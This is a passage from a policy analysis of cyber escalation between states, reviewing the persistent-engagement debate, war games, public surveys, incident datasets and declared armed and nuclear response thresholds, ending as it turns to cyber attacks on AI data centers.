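The two camps also disagree about whether talking works better. In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Healey and Snyder, citing former US officials and the security company FireEye, credit American political pressure with one of the steepest declines in hostile activity. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in an article also titled *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, call the agreement a failure because Chinese hackers kept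 stealing from American companies. Both could be partly right if the theft fell sharply and later rose again, which would mean the agreement produced only temporary restraint.

### Has anyone agreed to anything?

James Miller, the former Pentagon official who warned about incentives to strike first in cyberspace, supports persistent engagement but rejects the idea of agreed competition. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*, he and Pollard (2019) argue that calling China's theft or Russia's election interference "agreed" makes hostile acts sound legitimate. They also object to treating cyberspace separately from other areas of conflict. North Korea's hackers attacked Sony over a film, and the United States answers hacking with sanctions and indictments, so a limit on cyber operations alone leaves out much of the dispute. Finally, states cheat on agreements,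 as Russia has by maneuvering ships and aircraft dangerously despite a 1972 agreement that forbids it.

Miller and Pollard still expect rivals to learn from repeated contact, but they want governments to add "explicit communication of limited intent" and avoid alarming moves elsewhere, such as large exercises near a rival's border. A rival that sees no troops massing has better evidence of limited aims than the cyber operation alone could provide.

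Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, argued that the space in which states are "allowed to compete" must be very small, because Washington condemns so many operations. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence ‘Agreed Competition’*, reply that the United States can dislike and fight an operation without considering it against the rules. Their example is North Korea, which steals money by hacking while the United States tries to stop it. Neither country has manipulated the currency itself in a way that would undermine the global financial system, and Fischerkeller and Harknett take this as a sign of a tacit limit.

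But North Korea steals money, so it has its own reasons to want money to keep its value. It might avoid attacking the currency even if it had never considered what Washington would accept. To distinguish a tacit agreement from self-interest alone, an observer would need a case in which a state gave up something it wanted because its rival was doing the same.

Fischerkeller later went further, arguing in *A Cyber Persistence Way to Norms* (2022) that persistent operations could help build new rules of customary international law. Such law depends on what states do and what they accept as legally required, which is hard to establish when they deny what they have done.

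Smeets also objected that hackers often work through servers in other countries, so a state that defends forward may disrupt machines in a friendly one. Atkins warns that civilian organizations may be using the same servers. A Russian news outlet said it lost servers in the 2018 attack, including some in Estonia, a NATO ally. Cyber Command can avoid such trespassing through its "hunt forward" missions, but these require a host government to invite it to search for intruders.

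### The American aim of dominance

Cyber Command still describes itself as "persistently engaged", but American officials now speak more of winning. According to Healey and Snyder, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber has said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". They find the Trump administration's 2026 strategy less dramatic than its 2018 strategy, in which the administration complained that Americans had taken their supremacy in cyberspace for granted. Cyber Command's new head comes from special operations, whereas his predecessors came from signals intelligence, and Healey and Snyder expect this to encourage a more aggressive approach.

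They contrast a competition for dominance with a balanced one, in which neither side wants or expects to win outright. In a balanced competition, each side can keep to limits because it would lose more than it gained by escalating. A state seeking dominance may also hold back, because it fears uncontrolled escalation and expects to gain the advantage later without escalating. Its rival would be wrong to take such restraint as evidence of limited aims.

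The aim of dominance also conflicts with Fischerkeller and Harknett's own advice. In their reply to Smeets, they wrote that a state with a lasting advantage should show restraint so that the loser does not turn to war. China or Russia could hardly count on that restraint after hearing that the United States intends to dominate.

### Britain says it is attacking

On November 20, 2026, Sky News published an interview with General Sir Rob Magowan, who heads Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command. Asked whether the National Cyber Force was conducting offensive operations, he replied, "Absolutely". Britain set up the force in 2020 with military personnel and officers from its intelligence agencies, including GCHQ and MI6.

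Newsweek and others reported that Magowan had confirmed operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. His words were slightly less direct in a fuller account, InternetUA's *Британія проводить наступальні кібероперації проти Росії, Китаю, Ірану та КНДР* (2026). When asked whom the missions targeted, he said those four countries threatened Britain and were carrying out cyber operations themselves. He said they needed to understand that "there's going to be a cost".

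Magowan also said that Britain was operating in a "gray zone" below the threshold of conflict, a threshold close to the upper limit of agreed competition. The four governments could learn from this who was acting and get some idea of how far it would go. But he admitted to a program, not to any particular operation. A Russian officer whose server had failed the week before would still not know whether Britain was responsible, what had provoked the attack or what would make it stop. The Russian state outlet Sputnik presented the interview as a confession in *UK Military Admits Carrying Out Cyberattacks Against Russia* (2026).

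Healey told Newsweek that if governments are being more open about cyber operations to intimidate rival states, "it's been long clear that doesn't work". Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks had left little doubt about American abilities, he said, yet attacks did not fall, and rivals hurried to catch up. He suspects officials talk about cyber operations mainly because they are now a normal part of military work, and because talking helps commands win bigger budgets and politicians look active.

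Healey's examples show that knowing about a rival's power does not reliably deter attacks. British operations may still harm hacking groups, which can lose servers and months of work and yet carry on. Magowan said his units were succeeding but gave no examples, so outsiders can't check how much damage they do.

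## Do cyber attacks provoke escalation in war games, surveys and the historical record?

Outsiders can rarely check what a government says about its cyber operations, and they know even less about how the target interpreted them. Researchers have therefore relied on war games with officials and students, surveys of how the public would respond to an attack, and counts of publicly known incidents. Most of this work finds that cyber attacks seldom provoke a violent response. But a mild response does not show that the target understood the attacker's intent to be limited, and the same was true of the American operations against Russia and Iran.

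### Officials who did not hit back

Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six strategic games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. In each game, 150 to 200 American officials and experts faced a crisis and could use any instrument of national power. The adversary and the intensity of the crisis varied across games.

In five of the six games, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to launch a cyber attack, and they repeatedly said that a cyber attack could lead to nuclear war. But no American team chose to respond when the adversary launched cyber attacks against them. Some of those attacks were very large, reaching what Schneider calls "nuclear effects in allied countries".

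The players feared a reaction they did not have themselves when they were the target. They may have overestimated the danger, or they may have been right that a weaker adversary would react more strongly than the United States.

The organizers told the players who was behind the attack, so doubts about attribution can't explain the restraint. Schneider suggests that Americans may feel strong enough to absorb a cyber attack, or that a virtual attack doesn't cause the gut reaction that a bomb does. One player said, "this is cyber—it's different psychologically". Neither explanation requires the players to have seen the attack as limited. They held back even when the attack was enormous, so their restraint is poor evidence that a target can tell a limited attack from an unlimited one.

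The exception among the six games was due to the American team's leader, who was unusually willing to take risks. The team opened with cyber attacks on domestic and military targets and followed them with a large conventional offensive, so a rival would have been wrong to take the cyber attacks as a sign of restraint.

### Attacks on nuclear command systems

The Naval War College games differed in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of cyber weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) solved this by running the same game repeatedly, with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included soldiers, officials, academics and students. About 71 percent were American, and roughly one in seven was a cyber expert.

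Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded, and the players learned that it was considering using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly varied whether a team had access to the neighbor's nuclear command system and whether it learned that the neighbor had access to its own. Such access could probably stop a country from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. The descriptions of the two kinds of access used almost identical language, including the same warnings about uncertainty.

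| Could attack the neighbor's nuclear command | Own nuclear command vulnerable | Went on nuclear alert, first scenario | Attacked nuclear command by cyber means, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 28% | Just over 30% for both groups without access | None |
| No | No | 28% | Just over 30% for both groups without access | None |

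No team in the game explained a nuclear attack by a fear of losing control of its weapons, although many scholars had expected vulnerable states to use nuclear weapons early for that reason. On vulnerable teams with no access of their own, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some players doubted that their weapons would work.

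This partly eases Acton's worry that a state might panic on finding an intruder in its nuclear networks. But the players read about the vulnerability in a briefing, rather than discovering an implant mid-crisis and having to guess what else was there.

Teams acted more dangerously when they had a cyber weapon than when they feared one. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable or destroy the neighbor's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 planned a cyber attack on the neighbor's command system, and 19 of the 39 combined it with attacks by other means. The access seemed to create a period in which bombing the neighbor's missiles would be safe. The figures for actual nuclear use are less reliable because each group had fewer than about 30 teams, so the 21 percent is only about six teams and the 11 percent about three.

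The players' explanations suggest that a target may not see a cyber attack as limited even when the attacker does. Many said they had attacked the nuclear command system because doing so was covert, perhaps deniable, and therefore less escalatory than an air strike. But one vulnerable team planned to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons in reply to either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and to tell the neighbor about this plan.

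Each team played without an opponent and submitted a written plan, so the game did not measure how often anyone noticed or understood a signal. Teams could also be confused about what they were signaling. "Try to keep undercover", one team wrote, "but our goal is to show we can defend ourselves". A neighbor that could not trace the attack could hardly learn from it that the team could defend itself.

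The researchers deliberately gave players an extreme weapon that would probably exist only if a country had built a very centralized command system with few backups. The game is therefore a weak guide to how a government would react to the loss of, say, a port's computers. Schneider (2026) has since made the structure of command networks central to her account of nuclear risk. She argues that highly centralized networks can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled ones make accidental or inadvertent escalation more likely.

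Its results are also hard to reconcile with those of the older games, in which officials avoided cyber attacks because they thought them too provocative. The later players faced an equal adversary rather than a weaker one, and many were not officials. The researchers also gave half of them a weapon that seemed likely to work. Having the weapon can't fully explain the difference, since nearly a third of the teams without it still included it in their plans. Perhaps people had come to see cyber attacks as more ordinary by then. Whatever the reason, a government can't safely assume that its rival's officials consider a cyber attack as provocative as its own officials do.

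### What the public says it would do

The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019) reports a survey by the political scientists Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano. YouGov asked about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel to advise an imaginary country, Green, in a crisis with its rival, Purple. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a history of territorial disputes. For half of the respondents, the crisis began with a cyber incident. Independently of that, half could choose from a list of responses that included cyber operations.

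| Country | De-escalate | Respond proportionally | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Escalation was the least popular choice in all three countries. By the brief's counts, 10.5 percent of people across the three countries chose to escalate when the crisis began with a cyber incident, and 10.3 percent when it did not. Such a small difference among nearly 3,000 people is good evidence that the word "cyber" did not make them angrier.

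Jensen and Valeriano go further and conclude that cyber operations offer a way out of a crisis. Their survey supports this less well. When cyber responses were available, 46.0 percent of respondents wanted to de-escalate, compared with 45.4 percent when they were not. Even this comparison may mean little, because respondents chose between de-escalating, matching and escalating before they saw any list of responses, as Michael Fischerkeller points out in his Atlantic Council essay on crises. The list could hardly have influenced their choice. He adds that the researchers decided which responses counted as de-escalatory, so the survey could not show whether a rival would see them that way.

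The responses people picked afterward are better evidence that cyber operations can substitute for force. Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, 42 percent (110 of 262) of those without cyber options chose a show of military force, compared with 27 percent (66 of 246) of those with them. For Russians, the share fell from 51 to 38 percent. A longer list of options would draw some people away from any single one, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, Lonergan's theory of restraint would predict this shift for the side choosing the response.

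The few who escalated are a reason for caution. Of the 77 Russians who chose to escalate and had cyber options, 24 picked an attack on nuclear command systems, their most common cyber response. Of the 54 Americans in the same position, 8 did so. According to the brief, the low American figure is statistically significant, but the Russian preference is not.

In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people react to the damage or to the weapon. They told Americans about an attack on a US power plant and varied whether the attacker had used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. People were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyber attack, even when they thought the attacks were of comparable size. Fischerkeller reads the result to mean that people see cyber options as different in kind from conventional and nuclear ones.

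That would help an attacker who wants to show a limit, because "only cyber" could work like Schelling's "no gas". But the public can recognize the boundary without believing that the attacker will stay behind it. The respondents judged one completed attack, and nobody asked them what they expected the attacker to do next.

Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin challenged the emphasis on weapons in a 2023 experiment that varied the means of attack, the damage, and the certainty and speed of attribution. They found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the damage, and concluded that the covertness of an attack mattered more than whether it was cyber or physical. If so, part of the tolerance for real cyber attacks may come from doubt about who was responsible. An attacker that admits to an operation to explain its limits would remove that doubt, and could reduce that tolerance.

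Public opinion is also only one influence on a government. A leader who learns of an attack through secret intelligence may never have to consult the public about it, and will know things about the rival that survey respondents don't.

### Counting incidents between rivals

Valeriano, Jensen and Ryan Maness of the Naval Postgraduate School built the main dataset on how states actually behave, the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, it includes only incidents between pairs of states that are active rivals (hence "dyadic") and leaves out ordinary crime. Each entry is a whole operation, which may contain thousands of attacks. An entry needs a news report and, in the latest version, a technical report as well.

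The coders also rate severity from one, for probing a network, to ten, for massive loss of life. None of the 433 incidents in the 2022 version, which covers 2000 to 2020, scores above six. Espionage makes up 61 percent of the incidents, simple disruptions such as floods of traffic 28 percent, and attacks that damage or degrade something 10.7 percent.

In a 2019 Cato Institute analysis, Valeriano and Jensen used an earlier version of the dataset, which covered 272 operations up to 2016. They found that the target responded with a cyber operation within a year in 89 cases, or about 33 percent. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website. Responses were usually no more severe than the original operation.

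The remaining 35 responses were more serious, but 25 of them were American actions against repeated Russian and Chinese hacking. The record of serious retaliation therefore mostly reflects American behavior, and all of it predates the United States' adoption of persistent engagement in 2018. The dataset has few cases that could show whether China or Russia would respond to American attacks with the same moderation.

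It is also hard to tell a response from a coincidence when rivals hack each other all the time. Suppose that a state launches a recorded operation against its rival about once every 30 months, whatever the rival does. The chance that it launches at least one in the year after being attacked is

1 − (29/30)¹², or about 33 percent.

This matches the response rate in the data, even though the hypothetical state never retaliates. The numbers are invented, and the coders may have had good reasons for linking particular operations. But the response rate alone cannot show that targets were responding to anything, let alone that they recognized a limit and matched their responses to it.

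The count also has errors in the other direction. It omits secret retaliation and, as Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge, sanctions, indictments and other responses outside cyberspace. They also expect that many operations stay secret for every one the public hears of. Some of those probably stayed secret because the target never noticed them.

The low severity scores suggest that escalation was rare simply because most operations did little damage. Most of the entries are spying, which governments expect of one another, and only about 40 of the 272 operations were meant to degrade or destroy anything. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the usual explanations for the lack of war likewise rest on the limited impact of cyber capabilities and the way states have used them so far. Both could change. Incidents at level four more than doubled between the two versions of the dataset, to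 115, and rose from roughly 20 to 27 percent of the total. Part of that increase could come from better data collection, since the new version added sources.

*Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation*, a 2026 article in *Computers & Security*, argues that researchers rarely measure escalation by transparent rules and often use the number or severity of incidents instead. But a more severe incident doesn't necessarily cross a threshold that one side cares about. A modest attack on a nuclear command network could cross one, while a much costlier attack on a retailer might not.

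### The crises that are missing from the data

Fischerkeller's main objection is that all this evidence comes from the wrong conditions. He wrote in January 2022 that no two nuclear-armed peers had ever used cyber operations against each other in a militarized crisis, by which he means a confrontation with high stakes, little time and a raised chance of war. He also checked the disputes in the dataset and found that none included such a crisis. By comparison, about 23 percent of the disputes in a standard dataset on military confrontations did.

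A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Earlier research found no case in which a state answered another state's cyber attack with armed force. If each of the 272 operations had carried the same independent risk *p* of causing a war, the chance of seeing no war at all would be

(1 − *p*)²⁷².

This probability falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1.1 percent, so the risk from a typical operation was probably lower than that. For the 40 or so operations meant to do damage, the same calculation can rule out only risks above about 7 percent. There are no cases of operations during a crisis between nuclear-armed peers, so the calculation can't rule out any level of risk for them.

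He also argues that crises may be different, because an attack whose effects can be undone could encourage the target to press harder. American military doctrine suggests that such attacks carry less risk of retaliation, and Fischerkeller and Harknett themselves recommended them for everyday competition. In a crisis, he now argues, a reversible attack leaves the attacker an easy way to back down, so the target may conclude that the attacker lacks the will to go on. On this view, the crisis would get worse because the target had correctly read the message of restraint. He thinks China would be especially likely to react this way in a confrontation over Taiwan, since its leaders are said to believe that the United States is in decline.

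This argument comes from theories of Cold War bargaining, and no crisis has tested it either. He also uses the war games selectively. He cites the Naval War College players' fear that cyber attacks would cause escalation, but not the finding that every American team declined to respond when it was attacked. Only the second finding concerns how targets behave, and it favors his opponents.

The record contains some confrontations that come closer to what he has in mind. In November 2015 Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian jet. Jensen and Valeriano describe how Russia responded by flooding Turkish networks with traffic and making economic threats rather than using military force. Neither this confrontation nor the one between the United States and Iran in 2019 became a war. But Turkey and Iran had no nuclear weapons and were much weaker than the countries that launched the cyber attacks,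 so they had strong reasons to hold back, whatever they thought the attacker intended.

The best reply to Fischerkeller is that studies using different methods have reached similar results. Schneider and colleagues note that case studies, experiments and war games have all found little or no sign that cyber operations increase violence in crises. These methods have different weaknesses. Survey respondents risk nothing by their answers, but case studies cover decisions that had real consequences for governments. Most real incidents are mild, but war games put players in serious crises, and their designers can make the attacks as severe as they like. If cyber attacks strongly tended to provoke war, at least one of these methods would probably have shown it.

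This agreement is fairly persuasive on whether people want to answer a cyber attack with force. It cannot settle whether targets understand limits, because the surveys and *Hacking Nuclear Stability* gave participants no live opponent. In the Naval War College games, the organizers told players who had attacked them, which a real target might need weeks to establish. A more direct experiment would have one team choose an attack and privately record how far it meant to go. A second team would see only what a victim's investigators could find, and would estimate who had attacked and what would come next. Comparing the two teams' answers, with and without a message from the attacker, would measure how well the second team understood the intended limit.

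## When do states say they would answer a cyber attack with armed or nuclear force?

An attacker that wants to keep an operation limited has to know how much its target will tolerate. Several governments have said publicly when a cyber attack might lead them to use armed force or nuclear weapons. Most of them refer to the damage an attack does, and the United States and Russia also single out certain targets, but few say much about the attacker's aim.

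### The legal test of "scale and effects"

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other but lets a state defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice ruled that an armed attack differs from lesser uses of force, such as border incidents, in its "scale and effects". The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, adopted the same test. Under this test, a cyber attack that opens a dam and drowns a town's residents is an armed attack, because bombing the dam would be one, but stealing the dam's plans is not.

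Most of the manual's experts thought the attacker's intention was irrelevant, so a spying operation that unexpectedly does serious damage to the target's infrastructure could still be an armed attack. This view is practical because a government can see the damage long before it can establish the motive. But the law is not entirely settled. In a 2003 case over American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the court gave weight to the lack of evidence that the missile and mines in question had been aimed specifically at the United States.

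Intent matters more at the next step, because force in self-defense must be necessary. If an attacker has plainly finished, an armed reply looks like punishment, which is illegal. An attacker that could prove its limited intent would therefore have a good legal argument against retaliation, even if its operation counted as an armed attack. But attackers can rarely prove this, and the target can claim that more attacks are coming.

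Wilson and Donnelly, in *Cyber Operations and the Threshold for Cyber Warfare*, want to replace the damage test with one based on the target. Under their proposal, an attack on a hospital or nuclear plant would be an act of war whether or not it succeeded. One of their examples is Triton, a program that attackers put into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. An error in the code made the controllers shut the plant down, so there was no explosion and little damage to measure. A rule based on the target would be easier to recognize, much like Schelling's "no gas". But it could turn a failed intrusion into grounds for war while investigators were still arguing about its purpose.

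### When governments say they might use armed force

The White House's *International Strategy for Cyberspace*, published in May 2011, said the United States would, "when warranted", respond to hostile acts online as it would to "any other threat to our country". The response could be military, though the United States would try other options first whenever it could. The passage does not define "when warranted" or "hostile acts", so it sets no threshold of damage, target or aim and leaves the matter to the president's judgment. The United States has also long held that any illegal use of force can justify self-defense, whereas most states say only a more serious "armed attack" can.

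NATO's threshold depends on how much damage a cyber attack does. Article 5 of its treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. At their 2014 summit in Wales, NATO leaders declared that a cyber attack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that the cumulative impact of several significant cyber attacks might amount to an armed attack.

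This addition makes it harder for an attacker to stay below the threshold. The attacker could keep every operation small and still cross it through their combined damage, which it cannot calculate because the leaders did not explain how they would add up the damage. Crossing the threshold need not lead to war, because Article 5 leaves each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary". NATO leaders reaffirmed their commitment to Article 5 in Ankara in July 2026, according to NATO (2026).

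Britain's threshold also depends on damage. Attorney General Jeremy Wright said in a 2018 speech that a cyber operation would justify self-defense if it caused, or imminently threatened, death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack. One of his examples was an operation that killed many people by interfering with a nuclear reactor.

France set out a similar test in a 2019 defense ministry paper, and like NATO it would add up the effects of several attacks. France comes closest to considering the attacker's aim. When deciding whether an operation that did no physical damage was a use of force, it would consider the effects the attacker intended as well as the actual ones, along with the target and other circumstances. However, this covers only the intended effects of a single operation. If an attacker meant to cause one small blackout and then stop, the test would not take the plan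 to stop into account.

China does not appear to have published a comparable threshold. In a 2021 position paper, its foreign ministry urged caution in applying the law of war to cyberspace and warned against turning cyberspace into a new battlefield. Rivals can't tell from the paper which cyber attacks would lead China to use force.

### Nuclear thresholds

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) states that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilians or infrastructure and attacks on nuclear forces, their command systems or the sensors that warn of a launch. Infrastructure could include a power grid or perhaps an AI data center. The threshold therefore combines damage with the type of target, with no mention of the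 attacker's aim.

The main policy statement does not mention cyber attacks either. Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018) compared the final text with a leaked draft and found that the published version dropped a reference to attacks on nuclear command systems "in space and cyber space". But the final review still listed cyber among the strategic threats the United States should hedge against.

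In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), officials said a nuclear response to a cyber attack was possible but did not specify what would cause one. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan called the review's new language a stabilizing clarification. Michael Gordon of the *Wall Street Journal* asked whether the Pentagon meant to threaten nuclear retaliation for a damaging cyber attack, since everyone was reading the language that way. John Rood, the under secretary for policy, replied that the context would matter and that some ambiguity strengthened deterrence. He said the response to a strategic attack with substantial effects on infrastructure and people could "perhaps" include nuclear weapons.

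The Biden administration narrowed the wording in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), which says nuclear weapons would deter nuclear attack and a "narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first but decided against it because rivals were developing non-nuclear means of doing strategic damage. It kept the promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American threshold for nuclear use therefore depends on who the attacker is, which the United States may not know for weeks after a cyber attack.

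The second Trump administration has not published a full posture review. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March that the policy from Trump's first term was "very good". *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that in August Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said declaratory policy would not change. It is unclear whether this means the broader 2018 wording or the narrower 2022 wording. Their review will also recommend more options for limited nuclear use, but they gave little indication of whether the United States might use them first.

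Russia's threshold comes closest to depending only on what is attacked. The Foreign Ministry's official English text of the country's doctrine, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), lists five conditions that could lead to nuclear use. One covers "actions by an adversary affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure" if disabling those elements would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. Read literally, this condition requires an adversary only to affect such a system, not disable it, so an intrusion that did no damage might qualify.

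The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), an informal translation from the US Naval War College, uses "a strike" instead of "actions". A strike suggests missiles, but the Russian noun, *vozdeystvie*, means having an effect on something, which covers hacking more easily. According to War on the Rocks, a similar clause appeared in the 2020 version, and the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich wrote that Russian experts widely understood it to include cyber threats.

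The best-known change to Russia's nuclear doctrine in 2024 concerned conventional attacks. Arms Control Today's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains that Russia had previously reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if such an attack threatened "the very existence of the state". Now a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus is enough. Because this condition refers to conventional weapons, it is unclear whether a cyber attack alone could meet it. Other parts of the doctrine do mention aim. For example, actions "aimed at" destroying environmentally hazardous facilities are among the dangers that Russia's nuclear forces are meant to deter, but that list does not set conditions for nuclear use.

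China has the simplest position, which is that it will not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) reprints this promise. If China keeps it, China would not answer a cyber attack with nuclear weapons, however much damage the attack did. American planners are not certain that it will, and according to the 2022 US review, China's growing arsenal could allow it to adopt limited first use.

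Britain and France are deliberately vague. In 2021 Britain repeated its assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, but reserved the right to review it if emerging technologies threatened harm comparable to that from chemical or biological weapons. Those technologies could include cyber attacks, which would again be judged by the damage they cause. France's nuclear forces protect its "vital interests" against any form of aggression by a state, but France does not say exactly what those interests are.

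### What states have actually done

No state is known to have answered another state's cyber attack with armed force. Iran did not use force after Stuxnet, although some of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought the damage at Natanz amounted to an armed attack. NATO members also did not use force after NotPetya or after the attacks on Polish energy plants and French refrigerators.

Albania apparently came closer to invoking Article 5. In July 2022 attackers disrupted its government's online services, and Albania blamed Iran. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, later said he had considered asking for NATO's collective defense. He expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

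Armed forces have, however, attacked hackers who did not work for a recognized state. In August 2015 an American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker for the Islamic State, in Syria. In May 2019, shortly after an attempted cyber attack, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber operatives. Israel said it had already stopped the attempt, so the air strike was hardly a measured reply to damage. Both strikes took place during wider fighting, so they show that hackers can be military targets in a war but are weak evidence that hacking alone would start one.

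International law permits self-defense but does not require it, so a government may privately consider a cyber attack serious enough to justify force and still decide that a war would be worse. Wilson and Donnelly conclude from the mild response to NotPetya that the threshold for war is too high, but that response may instead reflect such a decision. A rival sees only that the government did not use force, and may wrongly conclude that the same attack would be safe next time.

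Nuclear thresholds are even harder to infer from conduct. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck Russian strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Russian doctrine would not necessarily have called for a nuclear response, because Russia could still have retaliated with missiles from land and sea. An attacker can't tell from this case whether Russia would be as restrained about a cyber attack on the communications that all its nuclear forces need.

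### Does vagueness deter?

Defenders of vagueness fear that a rival would treat a precise line as permission to do anything just short of it. If the United States announced that it would use force only after a cyber attack killed 100 people, an attacker could shut down hospitals and aim to kill 90. A government that draws a clear line also has to act when someone crosses it or lose credibility. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that nuclear powers are commonly ambiguous about when they would use nuclear weapons. Russian doctrine includes the principle of keeping adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use.

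The logic of deterrence by vagueness is simple. A cautious attacker holds back if

chance of an armed reply × cost of that reply > gain from the operation.

If a reply would do the attacker 30 times as much harm as it stood to gain, a 5 percent chance of a reply is enough to deter it, but a 2 percent chance is not. The attacker will probably lower its estimate of that chance each time an attack goes unanswered, so years of restraint can weaken the threat even if the target's real threshold never changes. The attacker may then cross that threshold while believing that it has kept its attack limited.

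Vagueness therefore works best against an attacker that has room to be cautious. In calm times, a state that wants only to delay a weapons program can choose an operation far below any plausible threshold. In a crisis, it may need to do more and have less time to judge what the target will accept. The attacker may also misjudge the threshold if the target counts several attacks together, or if the system it wants to disable has a second purpose it doesn't know about.

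The Pentagon's 2022 review shows the conflict between these goals. American nuclear policy is supposed to complicate an adversary's calculations, but in a crisis the United States also wants to correct mistaken beliefs about its intentions and war aims. It could try to be vague about how it would respond to an attack and clear about the limits of its own attacks. But a rival that has learned to expect deliberate ambiguity from Washington may not believe what it says about those limits.

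### Shared systems and signals in a nuclear crisis

Both the American and the Russian thresholds give special protection to systems that support nuclear forces, but many of these systems also serve conventional forces, which makes the thresholds less clear. An early-warning satellite can detect both nuclear launches and the short-range missiles that armies use in conventional wars. An attacker might blind an American satellite for an hour only to protect its own conventional missiles, but in the terms of the 2018 US review, it would still have attacked American warning systems. The danger is greater if a country mistakes spying for an attack, as Acton worries, because it could then fear for its nuclear forces before anyone had disabled anything.

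Some officials have tried to extend such protection through public warnings. In March 2022, during the invasion of Ukraine, a group linked to the hacker collective Anonymous claimed to have shut down the control center of Russia's space agency. Russia denied it but warned that a cyber attack on its satellites would justify war. No government clearly controlled the volunteers who made the claim, so a strict rule that any attack on certain targets justifies war could have let them start a war between states.

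Lonergan and the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in War on the Rocks in 2022 that a deliberate signal could be more dangerous than a secret intrusion. They think cyber operations are fairly unlikely to cause nuclear escalation by accident, because nuclear systems are difficult to get into, states try to keep such operations secret, and the rival would have to discover one at just the wrong moment. But the rival has to notice a signal for it to work, and a credible signal also has to meaningfully affect the systems the rival values most. A state that meets both requirements removes the conditions that made escalation unlikely.

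Suppose the United States briefly disrupted a Russian nuclear communications link to warn Moscow against using nuclear weapons. American officials might see this as a limited demonstration, since the link would soon work again and nobody would have died. But Russian doctrine names interference with such systems as a reason for nuclear use, and Russian officers could not be sure that the disruption was over. They might respond by dispersing missiles, readying warheads or letting lower-level commanders decide on a launch. The United States could mistake those precautions for preparations to attack. Even Lonergan, a leading advocate of the view that cyber operations can convey restraint, does not extend that view to nuclear crises.

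She and Yarhi-Milo worry especially about civilian leaders, who often describe cyber operations as messages. Chris Inglis, then the US national cyber director, suggested that adversaries should know they had "felt the hand" of whoever acted against them. Military commanders more often talk about disrupting an opponent's operations. This evidence comes from a few public remarks, and politicians have reasons to sound tough. Still, the difference could matter if a president ordered a signal without understanding what the targeted system did.

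They propose that the United States declare which cyber operations it will not carry out in a crisis, such as disruptive attacks on early-warning satellites. It could do this publicly or through an ally still talking to Moscow. Such a promise would be easier to understand than a small attack and would not require touching a nuclear system. But Russia could not check it by searching its own networks, since implants for spying and for attack look alike. The promise would be most useful before Russia found anything, when it could still affect how Russian officials interpreted an unexplained failure.

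## Could a cyber attack on an AI data center be limited, and be seen to be limited?

The thresholds governments have declared mostly depend on damage. A state's response to a cyber attack on one of its AI data centers would therefore depend on how much harm the attack did and how much more its victims feared. Some of these data centers serve almost no one but their owner, which could make the harm easier to limit than in attacks such as NotPetya. But the owner would have to work out what the intruder had done to models that are very hard to inspect.

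### What an AI data center contains and depends on

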